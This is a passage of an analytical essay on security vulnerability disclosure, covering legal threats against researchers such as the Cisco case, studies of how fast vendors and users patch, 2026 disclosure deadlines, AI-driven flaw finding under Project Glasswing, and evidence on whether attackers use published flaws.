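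Publicity probably brought some of this forward. Cisco had seen the attack privately in June and had asked for silence until the next year, but it issued an advisory within two days of the talk and the new checks within about three months. We can't know what it would have released by then without the publicity. Moss claimed that operators had patched thousands of routers they would otherwise have left alone, which is plausible, but he gave no source for the number.

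### The slides, DEF CON and later attacks

The injunction bound only Lynn and Black Hat. Black Hat's staff accidentally left the presentation on their web server, and Cisco's general counsel told Granick to prepare for a possible contempt hearing. Black Hat then persuaded the companies that it was a mistake. On 3 August, *More Lynn/Cisco Information* (Schneier, 2005) linked to more than a dozen copies of the presentation, while lawyers for ISS were sending letters demanding their removal. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that the information kept spreading despite the letters.

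The copies came from an earlier version that carried the ISS logo. Lynn had blacked out the most sensitive code on stage, so readers online could see more than the Las Vegas audience had.

The lawsuit also gave skilled people a reason to copy the work. On the Saturday night of DEF CON, half a dozen researchers sat in a hotel room with two Cisco routers and tried to reproduce Lynn's attack. One of them said it wouldn't take them six months, the time Lynn had needed (LinuxSecurity, 2005). It is unclear whether they succeeded.

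Schneier was right that Cisco's response drew far more attention to the attack, including from people who now wanted to build an exploit out of spite. He also argued that without the lawsuit the talk would have been one more obscure presentation. That overstates it a little, since taking over a Cisco router live would have been news at Black Hat in any year.

No known attacks followed from the talk. In November 2005 Cisco was not aware of any malicious use. Naraine reported at the time that the exploit code was publicly available, but Cisco had written only that the code existed and that Lynn had used it on stage. Four years later the router specialist Lindner wrote in *Cisco IOS Router Exploitation* (2009) that attackers did not appear to be exploiting flaws of this type. In the accompanying slides, *Router Exploitation* (2009), he traced the publicised break-ins to configuration mistakes,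 insiders and much simpler flaws. He considered unnoticed attacks unlikely because the routers were so fragile. This is good evidence against widespread attacks, but weaker evidence against attacks by a government agency that had practised on the same router model.

Attackers did take an interest in Cisco's routers, as Lynn had predicted. In 2015 investigators found malicious software called SYNful Knock on some of them, and Cisco said it had investigated six other cases of malware on IOS devices in the previous four years. But Cisco and the security company Mandiant concluded that whoever installed SYNful Knock had to have either a valid administrator's password or physical access to the router. The attackers did not need a flaw in the product, and stealing a password is a lot easier than exploiting a flaw as Lynn did.

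The injunction gained Cisco very little. It kept Lynn's own exploit out of circulation, but he had never intended to publish it and had once resigned to stop ISS from distributing it.

### Boston fare cards, cash machines and car keys

Other organisations have also tried to delay research. In August 2008, three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned a DEF CON talk about weaknesses in the Boston subway's fare cards. The transit authority sued two days beforehand and won a temporary restraining order, so the students cancelled. But DEF CON had already given attendees the slides on a CD, and the authority's public court papers included the students' confidential report, which contained details they had planned to leave out of the talk. Ten days after the order was issued, another judge refused to extend it, finding that the authority was unlikely to show that giving a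 talk broke the federal computer crime law.

The authority later dropped the case and worked with the students. In 2023 four teenagers presented their own attack on Boston's fare cards at DEF CON. This time the authority invited them in to explain it and asked them to obscure part of the method, which kept more of the details secret than the lawsuit had.

In 2009 Juniper, which had hired Lynn, withdrew a Black Hat talk by one of its researchers, Barnaby Jack, after a manufacturer asked for more time. Jack had planned to make a cash machine pay out money on stage. He moved to another company and gave the talk in July 2010, using machines from two makers. The delay was worthwhile because at least one of them, Triton, had used it to release a patch that owners could install. It did not keep the idea from criminals, who were already putting malware on cash machines in Russia and Ukraine in 2009.

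The longest delay involved a paper on car immobilisers by Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and two colleagues in the Netherlands. They had found weaknesses in a chip used by many carmakers, and told its manufacturer in November 2012, nine months before they were due to present the paper. In June 2013 Volkswagen and Thales, which had rights in the chip's secret algorithm, won an interim injunction from the High Court in London. The judge thought that the researchers had probably learned the algorithm from software of doubtful origin, and that publication would help car thieves. The researchers had argued that publication was in the public interest, and pointed out that anyone could buy the same software online.

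The paper appeared in August 2015 with one sentence removed. The two-year delay gave carmakers time to put better chips into some new models, but it did little for existing owners, because a repair meant replacing parts in both the car and the key. The judge's concern was still reasonable, because many thieves could follow a published method they could never have worked out from the software.

### Legal protection for researchers by 2026

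Someone who publishes a flaw can face claims under several areas of law at once. The vulnerability reporting guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, covers copyright, trade secrets, patents, contracts and criminal law. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2024) wrote a guide to these risks for researchers who are not lawyers, including a section on letters ordering them to stop.

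The criminal risk to security researchers in the United States has fallen since 2005, when Granick worried that breaking a software licence could count as a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The Supreme Court narrowed that law in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. In May 2022, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, meaning testing that aims to improve security and is designed to avoid harm. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or prevent companies from suing.

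Copyright law has also become less restrictive for security researchers. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. In 2001 the music industry invoked it against a Princeton team led by Edward Felten. The team withdrew a paper but presented it later that year. Since 2015 the Librarian of Congress has exempted good-faith security research, but the exemption must be renewed every three years. The October 2024 renewal lasts until October 2027.

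These changes would not have stopped Cisco from suing Lynn, because the exemption covers only bypassing digital locks, and Cisco's case rested on copyright in the code itself, trade secrets and contracts. He would probably have a good defence today, as he did then, but he would still have to pay a lawyer to argue it.

Researchers who test AI agents can also lose access to them. Lynn could attack a router he owned, but most AI agents run on the vendor's computers, and researchers reach them through accounts that the vendor can close without going to court. In 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre proposed that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts, and hundreds of researchers signed a letter in support. The same year, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a new exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in AI systems, partly because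 the obstacles came largely from companies' terms of service. In early 2026 HackerOne, which runs vulnerability-reporting programmes for other companies, published a voluntary safe harbour for AI research, which protects researchers only if the vendor has adopted it.

The public archive *Research Threats* has no recent record of a legal threat over an AI agent demonstration. The archive, run by disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for researchers, listed 75 confirmed incidents in July 2026, and none of those since mid-2021 concerned an agent. Threats over ordinary software have continued. In May 2026 a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse published several unpatched Windows flaws with working code, and Microsoft responded with a statement mentioning its Digital Crimes Unit and cooperation with the police. Many security people read this as a threat. Microsoft later said it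 did not intend legal action solely over legitimate research. In Germany, where the American policy does not apply, a court fined a programmer €3,000 after he reported that a company's software exposed customer data.

The absence of agent cases is only mildly reassuring, because the archive depends on people coming forward, and a researcher who gives in to a lawyer's letter may never mention it. *Under Pressure* (2026), a report on legal threats, notes that threats against security researchers have been studied less than those against journalists. Account closures would be even harder to count, since a vendor can say only that the researcher broke its terms of service.

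## Whether disclosure makes vendors and users patch faster

Arguments about disclosure often fail to distinguish the time a vendor takes to produce a patch from the time users take to install it. A demonstration may shorten one delay without affecting the other. Cisco had repaired its router flaw before Michael Lynn's talk in 2005, so the talk could only make customers install the patch sooner.

### The vendor's delay

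The best-known estimate of how disclosure affects vendors comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010). The study used vulnerability records from the early 2000s, drawn from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, which ran the Bugtraq mailing list, to test whether vendors released patches faster once a flaw was public.

Comparing average repair times would be misleading, because a flaw may be secret for 40 days and public for the next ten, and some vendors never release a patch at all. Arora and colleagues therefore estimated a hazard, which is the chance that a vendor releases a patch on a given day if it has not already done so. A common form of such a model is:

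h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βX + δD(t))

Here, t is the time since the vendor learned of the flaw, and h₀(t) is the baseline hazard. X stands for features such as the flaw's severity and whether the software is open source. D(t) is 0 while the flaw is private and 1 once it is public, so disclosure multiplies the hazard by exp(δ).

Arora and colleagues found that disclosure made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day, if they hadn't already released one. For example, if a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day while a flaw is private, it has an even chance of releasing one within about 69 days. If disclosure raises the daily chance to 2.5%, that falls to about 27 days. They also found that open-source vendors released patches faster than closed-source ones, and that vendors patched severe flaws sooner.

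The size of disclosure's effect is less certain than its direction, because nobody chose at random which flaws to publish. Attacks on a flaw may prompt both a researcher to publish it and the vendor to hurry. A researcher may also wait to publish until the vendor says a patch is nearly ready, and publication will then seem to have produced a patch that was coming anyway. But the estimate could also be too low, because CERT/CC's 45-day policy gave vendors a reason to start work before publication, and comparing private days with public ones credits that early work to privacy.

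### Deadlines of 90 days and less

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, has used the threat of publication more systematically than almost anyone. For years it gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, with a short grace period if a patch was nearly ready. Schoen (2022) reported in *A walk through Project Zero metrics* that vendors fixed 351 of the 376 flaws (93%) it sent them under this deadline between 2019 and 2021. Vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier, and only one flaw that year overran its deadline.

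That record is impressive, but no comparison group of vendors received the same reports without a deadline. Vendors probably also take a report from Google more seriously than one from a stranger. Microsoft took an average of 83 days to fix a bug and the Linux kernel's developers took 25, which suggests that some vendors work to the deadline while others hardly need one.

In 2021 Project Zero began waiting a further 30 days after a patch before publishing technical details, so that users had time to install it. The team now considers the resulting timeline "clearly insufficient" (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*), because language models help attackers find the same flaws independently and work out from a patch what it fixes. If attackers can identify a flaw from its patch almost immediately, withholding the details for another month protects few people and may lead users to believe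 the flaw is still secret. Project Zero will move to a 60-day disclosure window in February 2027 and a 30-day window in January 2028, according to Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*.

Anthropic announced a similar change three days after Project Zero. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for all others. The new limits apply to flaws reported from 1 January 2027, according to *AI找漏洞太快* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic will also turn to an outside coordinator if the people responsible for the software have not replied within 15 days, and will wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full details. It will negotiate a longer schedule for flaws in critical infrastructure and for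 those that require a change to a technical standard. The limit for flaws already under attack stays at seven days.

The old 90-day window was based on the assumptions that a flaw could stay private for a long time and that two people would seldom find it independently. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) links the change to rediscovery by AI. The risk of rediscovery is a good reason to want faster repairs, but it doesn't show that vendors can make them. In 2021, when vendors had far fewer reports to deal with, they took an average of 52 days, about three weeks longer than a 30-day deadline allows.

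Anthropic has not always enforced its own 90-day limit. IT之家 reports that some serious flaws had passed it without being published, and that Anthropic was giving the maintainers of the open-source software another 30 days. The extra time is considerate towards overworked volunteers, but vendors will work less hard to meet a deadline if they expect it to be extended.

### The users' delay

*The Attack of the Clones* (2015), by Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, is the classic study of how users install patches. The researchers used five years of data from 8.4 million Windows computers whose owners had agreed to share information with the security company Symantec. They matched the program files on each computer to vulnerable and patched versions of ten programs, including Chrome, Firefox, Word and Adobe Reader, and tracked how the number of exposed computers fell over time for 1,593 vulnerabilities.

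Nappa and colleagues found that patching began within a week before or after disclosure for 77% of the vulnerabilities they studied. They took this to mean that vendors react promptly, but coordinated disclosure would produce the same pattern, because the vendor and the researcher then publish the patch and the flaw together. Users installed patches fastest at first and then more slowly, and in the median case they took 45 days to patch half of the vulnerable computers.

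Exploits usually appeared much sooner than that. In the median case, at most 14% of the vulnerable computers had been patched when the exploit appeared. All but one of the exploits that Symantec had detected in real attacks appeared while more than half of the computers were still vulnerable.

Software developers took 24 days to patch half of their machines, and security analysts took 18. Security analysts presumably hear about most important flaws, so their figure roughly indicates what publicity could achieve if everyone paid attention. Patching at their pace would more than halve the delay, but attackers would still have over two weeks in which most machines were vulnerable. Automatic updates seem to have helped more. Chrome, which updated automatically, was the only program whose patches reached 90% of vulnerable computers for more than 90% of the groups of flaws the researchers tracked.

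Some users also believed they were safe when they weren't. A computer may hold several copies of the same faulty code, for example one in a browser and another in a document reader. Nappa and colleagues found 80 vulnerabilities in code shared by two programs, and the patches for the two programs came out up to 118 days apart, with a median gap of 11 days. Attackers may learn from the first patch how to attack the second program.

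These figures are dated, because many more programs now update themselves and Adobe has retired Flash Player, one of the ten programs. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* has newer figures for organisations, which often test patches before installing them. In the 2024 edition, Verizon estimated that organisations took about 55 days from a patch's release to repair half of the critical vulnerabilities on the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack. In 2025 it examined flaws in devices at the edge of company networks, such as those that let employees connect from home. Organisations fully repaired only about 54% of these flaws over the year, taking a median of 32 days.

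Organisations took weeks to patch a flaw even after a public warning that attackers were using it. A conference talk is unlikely to make them patch much faster. Some may not know they own the affected device, and others can't easily switch it off during working hours.

The delay before users install a patch is also more dangerous than it used to be. Silvanovich argues that it is now reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that no time passes between a patch's release and the flaw's exploitation. On that assumption, nearly every user is still exposed when attacks become possible, and a vendor that releases a patch in ten days instead of 50 also makes attacks possible 40 days sooner. A server-side fix avoids this delay because users don't have to install it.

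### Project Glasswing and the large vendors

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large American organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and build exploits for them with little human help. The 12 launch partners included Microsoft, Apple, Google, Cisco and Anthropic itself, and IBM joined in May. If repair depends on a fixed number of engineers, a sudden increase in newly found flaws should slow it.

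Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, tested this by comparing the 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from using the model. The method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in the Glasswing firms' monthly disclosures after they got access and subtracts the change at the Chinese firms over the same months. Anything that affected both groups in the same proportion drops out. The equation is:

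log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × (Glasswing firm after access)

From October 2025 to September 2026, the number of vulnerabilities published per month for each Glasswing firm rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms (β = 0.784). A typical Glasswing firm had previously published 29 a month and now published about 36 more a month. High-impact flaws rose even faster, to about two and a half times their earlier number. Flaws known to have been found by the firms' own teams rose from about four a month to 32.

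The size of the increase depends on which firms are compared. The Chinese firms are smaller, and Chinese law requires them to report flaws to a ministry within two days. The same calculation gives a rise of about 40% against 26 large firms from other countries. But Mosk had to end that comparison in May because some of those firms may have gained access in June.

Mosk found no sign that repairs had slowed. He measured vendors' delays using flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and passes them to vendors. It records when it sent each report and publishes an advisory after the vendor ships a fix. The Glasswing firms became somewhat faster at fixing these flaws relative to other vendors. The change could easily be chance, but the estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Mosk also looked at Linux distributors, which have to pass on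 other people's fixes. Their median time to ship a fix for a Glasswing firm's vulnerability was still one day.

Before the launch, the Glasswing firms had fixed only 28% of the Zero Day Initiative's reports within 90 days, far worse than Project Zero's record. The Initiative normally allows vendors 120 days, so vendors may be pacing themselves to whichever deadline they get. The two groups also report different kinds of flaws, which may explain some of the gap.

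As Mosk points out, the evidence on repair speed has a serious gap. It covers only flaws that vendors had fixed and disclosed, so it would miss a growing backlog of unfinished repairs. Such a backlog may well exist, since Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. Mosk also could not see whether users installed the patches.

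Large vendors have been able to ship more patches. In its May update on the project, Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual. Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly patches, according to The Next Web. The patches still have to reach users, who now have more to install.

### The queue in open-source software

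Large vendors can hire engineers or reassign them, but many open-source projects depend on a few maintainers, some of them volunteers. Anthropic has used its models to search open-source software too, and publishes running totals on a dashboard. A message on the security mailing-list site Openwall (2026) preserves the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to projects | Patched | Share patched | Not yet patched |
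|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

The share of reports that maintainers had patched doubled, but the number of unpatched reports tripled because Anthropic sent about 3,500 new ones while maintainers released about 530 patches. Many of the reports were recent, and maintainers had at least replied to 3,635 of them.

Most of the possible flaws the models have found have not reached a maintainer. The models had produced 37,966 candidates by November, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376. Anthropic describes human review as the slowest step, and says in *About this dashboard* that its teams also consider how many reports a maintainer already has. This adds a third delay, before the vendor's, during which the finder knows about a possible flaw and the vendor does not.

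VulnCheck, a security company, reported a much lower count of repairs. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, up 15 from September. VulnCheck called this "a staggering failure". *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated 217 as the number of flaws fixed.

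The dashboard's 629 is the better estimate of patches released, though it is still small compared with 5,087. A flaw's project appears in the ledger only after the disclosure window closes, which probably explains why the ledger's count lags. The counts already differed in September, when Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's claims with Anthropic's figures and concluded that the criticism is partly valid and partly based on a misreading.

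VulnCheck's claims about the quality of the reports are better supported. By November, the ledger listed more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Some of the unpatched flaws are therefore ones that a sensible maintainer might put off fixing or never fix.

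In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends vulnerability reports to open source projects that ask for them. Gooding (2026) explains in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* that the reports include proposed fixes. Kovacs (2026) notes in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that no human reviews the reports before maintainers receive them. The maintainers check the reports themselves, so projects don't have to wait in Anthropic's review queue. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of the 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and had nine left to assess.

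### Publicity when a vendor lacks capacity

Schneier's economic case for full disclosure applies best to a company that has the engineers to fix a flaw but has assigned them to other work. Fiat Chrysler was in roughly that position with its older Jeeps. The argument applies less well to a maintainer with 40 unread reports, who may already want very much to fix the bugs but lack the time.

Suppose two volunteers can repair five flaws a week and a research group sends them ten. If somebody then demonstrates one of the ten at a conference, the volunteers will probably repair it first, but they will still repair only five that week, so another flaw will wait longer. This is useful if the demonstrated flaw is the most dangerous of the ten, but harmful if it merely makes a good talk, since the volunteers will also have to answer journalists and worried users. The estimate by Arora and colleagues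 can't show which happens more often, because vendors could be repairing published flaws faster partly by delaying repairs to unpublished ones.

Publicity sometimes increases a project's capacity to fix flaws. In 2014 researchers announced a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and gave it a name, Heartbleed, and a logo. OpenSSL had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. After worldwide news coverage of the flaw, large technology companies agreed to pay for full-time developers. But Heartbleed affected a large part of the web, and the 680 projects to which Anthropic has sent reports can't all expect that much attention.

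Deadlines are harder to judge. If a project can't produce a patch in 30 days, publishing on day 31 tells attackers about a flaw that users can't fix. Keeping quiet isn't safe either, because someone else may find the flaw. Garrity found some sign of this in the ledger, where projects had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. The right deadline depends on how likely an attacker is to find the flaw during the extra wait, which nobody has measured well for current models. The exceptions that IT之家 lists in Anthropic's new policy don't include a shortage of people. That seems a mistake, because 30 days is reasonable for Microsoft, but two volunteers could miss the deadline through no fault of their own.

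A researcher working with such a project will usually do more good by sending a tested patch than by announcing a talk. If the deadline arrives without a fix, the researcher can first leave out the exploit and publish only a way for users to protect themselves, such as turning off the affected feature. Users can do this without waiting for the maintainers.

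## Whether attackers use what researchers publish

Withholding the details of a flaw protects users only if attackers would otherwise have used them. Attackers clearly do use published details sometimes, as with the Kia and Hyundai videos. But nobody has confirmed a malicious copy of the Jeep attack, and we can't tell from individual cases which outcome is more common.

Suppose a researcher publishes an exploit for a photo viewer on 1 March and criminals attack the viewer on 10 March. The dates fit, but the criminals may have built their own exploit in February. If their exploit repeats a spelling mistake from the researcher's code, they probably copied it. Even then, they might otherwise have found the flaw themselves by April, and publication would only have brought the attacks forward by a month. To prove that publication led to the attacks, an investigator has to show that they came after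 it, resemble the published technique, and would not have happened anyway.

Most data show only how soon attacks follow publication. For example, Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* reports that honeypots, decoy computers that record attacks, detected attacks on a Fortinet network device within six days of the release of exploit code. This suggests that attackers used the code, but a skilled attacker might have managed the attack in six days without it. To test this properly, researchers would have to publish a random half of a set of similar flaws and compare the attacks on each half. No vendor would agree to put its customers at risk this way, so researchers have had to study flaws that other people chose to publish or keep secret.

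### Attacks before and after disclosure

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang recorded traffic to 14 honeypots running several operating systems, during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. The honeypots had no legitimate users, which made attacks easy to pick out. The researchers searched the traffic for attempts to exploit 328 flaws chosen at random from a public database, and found attempts against only 44.

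From one period to the next, attacks on flaws that were public but unpatched rose by an average of 0.74 a day more than attacks on flaws that were still secret. Subtracting the change for secret flaws removes any general rise or fall in hacking over the year.

That result is weaker than it looks. The entire increase comes from the first three of the eight comparisons, between November 2002 and January 2003, and none of those three differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference averaged about zero in the other five.

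The estimated effect of a patch depends on the method. In the simple comparison, patching a published flaw reduced attacks by 0.48 a day. In a regression that allowed for lasting differences between flaws, patched flaws drew 0.17 more attacks a day than published ones without a patch. Arora and colleagues think attackers learn about flaws from patches, and their timing data fit this. On average, the first attack came 16 days after publication when a patch came out at the same time, and 40 days after when there was no patch. If attackers do learn from patches, cancelling a talk about a patched flaw does not keep the flaw secret. But the data include only 44 attacked flaws, too few to settle the size of any of these effects.

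*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) describes a study first published in 2012. Symantec had kept records of the program files that people downloaded to 11 million Windows computers from 2008 onwards, and its analysts later identified some of these files as exploits for particular flaws. Bilge and Dumitras used the download records to find when each of these files first appeared. If a file appeared before the flaw it exploited was public, the attack was a zero-day.

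They found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used in this way, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and 15 of the 18 vulnerabilities affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

That figure counts malware variants, meaning distinct malicious files. After disclosure, Symantec recorded between 183 and 85,000 more variants a day, depending on the flaw. Criminals can turn one exploit into thousands of different files by repackaging it to get past antivirus software. Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging alone could explain such a large rise, and suspect that many criminals reused exploits already known to work. Attacks probably did rise a great deal, as they suggest, but the number of victims may not have risen 100,000-fold.

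The 18 flaws are also unusual because attackers already had working exploits for all of them. Other criminals may have learned about the flaws from the disclosures, but the original attackers also had a reason to use their exploits more freely, since a patch was likely to make them worthless soon. Bilge and Dumitras mention that some buyers paid for exploits in instalments that were due only while the flaw remained unpatched. We therefore can't work out from the rise in attacks how many criminals learned something from a researcher.

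Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, come closer to the choice a researcher faces. They compared flaws that finders had disclosed fully with flaws that had gone through limited disclosure, also called coordinated disclosure. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack, at 960 firms. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to a seminar summary by Bhattacharya. They used one model to estimate the daily chance that a firm not yet attacked would suffer its first attack, much as the study of vendors estimated the daily chance of a patch.

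Full disclosure raised the chance of an attack, and attacks spread faster and reached more firms. But the total number of attacks was about the same as under limited disclosure, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws started sooner and ended sooner. In *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, an article for the LSE's business blog, Ransbotham and Mitra (2016) infer that full disclosure also made defenders act sooner, so attackers gave up and moved on to other flaws. They do not conclude that limited disclosure is better.

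The same number of attacks can still do more harm when spread across more firms, since ten attacks can then produce ten victims instead of one. The effect of full disclosure was also larger when people reported many vulnerabilities, perhaps because attackers take advantage of busy security staff. That is worrying for 2026, when people are reporting more vulnerabilities than ever.

People who publish flaws immediately may also look for different kinds of flaws than those who contact the vendor, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, this is the best of the three studies on whether full disclosure is worse than the alternative. It suggests that full disclosure makes attacks start earlier and spread more widely without increasing their number.

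### Why attackers ignore most published flaws

Most flaws never attract a known attack, whether or not somebody publishes them. Allodi, Massacci and Williams, in *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, explain this by treating a new exploit as an investment. They have in mind a criminal who attacks computers in bulk and already owns exploits that work on some share of them. That share shrinks as users install patches, but usually slowly. A new exploit takes work to build, and it brings in extra money only from computers that the old exploits can't reach. In simplified form, it is worth building when:

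r × N × (θ_new − θ_old) > C

Here, r is the income from each hijacked computer and N is the number of computers. θ_old is the share of computers that the existing exploits can reach, θ_new is the share they could reach with the new exploit added, and C is the cost of building the new exploit.

For example, suppose there are a million computers worth 10 cents each to a criminal, and a new exploit costs $5,000 to build. The criminal's existing exploit works on 300,000 of them. Another flaw in the same version of the same program might add only 10,000 computers, worth $1,000, so the criminal should ignore it, however severe it is. A flaw in a newer version that adds 200,000 computers would bring in $20,000, so it would be worth exploiting. The model therefore predicts that bulk attackers will use about one flaw per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and change their exploits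 slowly.

Allodi and colleagues tested this with Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers. They compared pairs of attacks on the same computers and found that, in every category of software, the second attack usually used the same flaw as the first. It took more than two years for attacks on a new flaw to outnumber repeat attacks on the old one. About 20% of pairs 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit.

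Attackers had often used two different flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, which seemed to contradict the prediction. A single pair of flaws accounted for this, and the second exploit was essentially a rearranged copy of the first. It took almost no effort to build, so the exception fits the theory rather well.

Symantec probably recognised old exploits more reliably than new ones, which would exaggerate how often attackers reuse them. The statistical model also explained only about 13% of the variation in how many computers attackers hit. The theory is about criminals who attack in bulk, while a spy who wants to read one minister's email may pay for an exploit that works on one computer. Still, other evidence supports the theory. Earlier studies that Allodi and colleagues cite found that the ready-made attack kits criminals used contained at most 10 to 12 exploits each.

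If the theory is roughly right, a public demonstration matters to bulk attackers mainly because it reduces C. A talk may save them months of research, and working code may save them more, but neither helps much if their old exploits still reach the same computers. The Kia videos, by contrast, reduced C almost to nothing.

### Exploitation rates in 2026

AI should also reduce C, because a model that can write exploits makes more flaws worth attacking. Individual cases show signs of this. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*, Hido Cohen of the security company Dream describes an attacker who built a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw became public and aimed it at government customers. Companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 the year before.

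The number of newly exploited vulnerabilities has grown more slowly than the number published. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports that VulnCheck recorded 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of the year, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number published grew by 45%. Newly exploited vulnerabilities were equal to 1.4% of newly published ones, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Garrity warns that exploitation often comes months or years after publication, so attacks may yet catch up. About 200 vulnerabilities were exploited within 31 days of publication, in line with 2024 and 2025.

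Attacks seem to be coming sooner. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share of exploited flaws with evidence of exploitation on or before publication day has not risen steadily. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) put it at 23.6% in 2024 and 29% in 2025, and it fell to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. The number of attacks in the first month also hardly changed, so the shorter median may partly reflect fewer old flaws being added to the list of exploited flaws.

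Garrity also looked at 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which Garrity takes as a sign that AI-found flaws are no more likely to be attacked than others. The comparison is rough because, with only 14 cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The two percentages are also calculated differently. The 1.4% is the number of newly exploited flaws, including old ones, divided by the number of newly published flaws, while the 1.3% is the share of a single group of flaws that attackers had exploited.

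A fairer comparison would include all flaws published in the first half of the year. The 1.4% implies a total of about 35,000, of which attackers had exploited about 200, or 0.6%, within 31 days. AI-found flaws could therefore be somewhat more attractive to attackers than average, though attackers had more than 31 days to exploit many of them and very little time to exploit others. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) notes that the main AI bug-hunting programmes began only in April and May.

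The rate also depends heavily on who is counting. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps an official list of exploited vulnerabilities, and the security company Flashpoint keeps its own. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives both totals for the same half-year. The last column below divides each total by an estimated 35,000 published flaws.

| Who counted | Exploited flaws, first half of 2026 | Share of published flaws |
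|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 495 | 1.4% |
| Flashpoint | 239 | 0.7% |
| CISA | 82 | 0.2% |

All three counts are small compared with the number of published flaws. But VulnCheck's count is six times CISA's, so a rise from 1.4% to 2%, for example, might only mean that someone had started searching more thoroughly.

The dates in public records of exploitation are even less reliable. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) collected public records on 3,758 exploited vulnerabilities, as of 3 November, to find out how long attackers had exploited each one before a patch existed. Only 15.7% of the vulnerabilities had dated evidence of a patch, and no record showed when anyone first told the vendor.

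For about two-thirds of the flaws, the supposed date of exploitation was the day a catalogue listed the flaw. CISA's catalogue listed 287 flaws on its first day in November 2021, but attackers did not start exploiting all of them that day. Only 875 dates came from a first detection by a honeypot or similar sensor. After Bonhomme and Dulaunoy excluded bulk listings and cases where they couldn't tell which date came first, 59 flaws remained with evidence of exploitation before evidence of a patch. The median gap was 7.6 days, but they warn that the true gap could be longer or shorter.

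These problems also affect claims that attackers are getting faster. If catalogues start listing flaws sooner, the measured time to exploitation will fall even if attackers behave as before. Cohen's nine-hour case is better evidence that fast attacks are possible, though one case can't show how common they are.

### Flaws that attackers would have found anyway

Some attackers already know about a flaw when it becomes public. In VulnCheck's figures, about a quarter of exploited flaws had been exploited by the day of publication. The proportion is much higher in data from Google's Mandiant, which Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite. Mandiant tracked 138 exploited flaws that became public in 2023, and attackers had used 97 of them as zero-days. Mandiant investigates serious break-ins, so it probably sees more attackers who can find flaws themselves.

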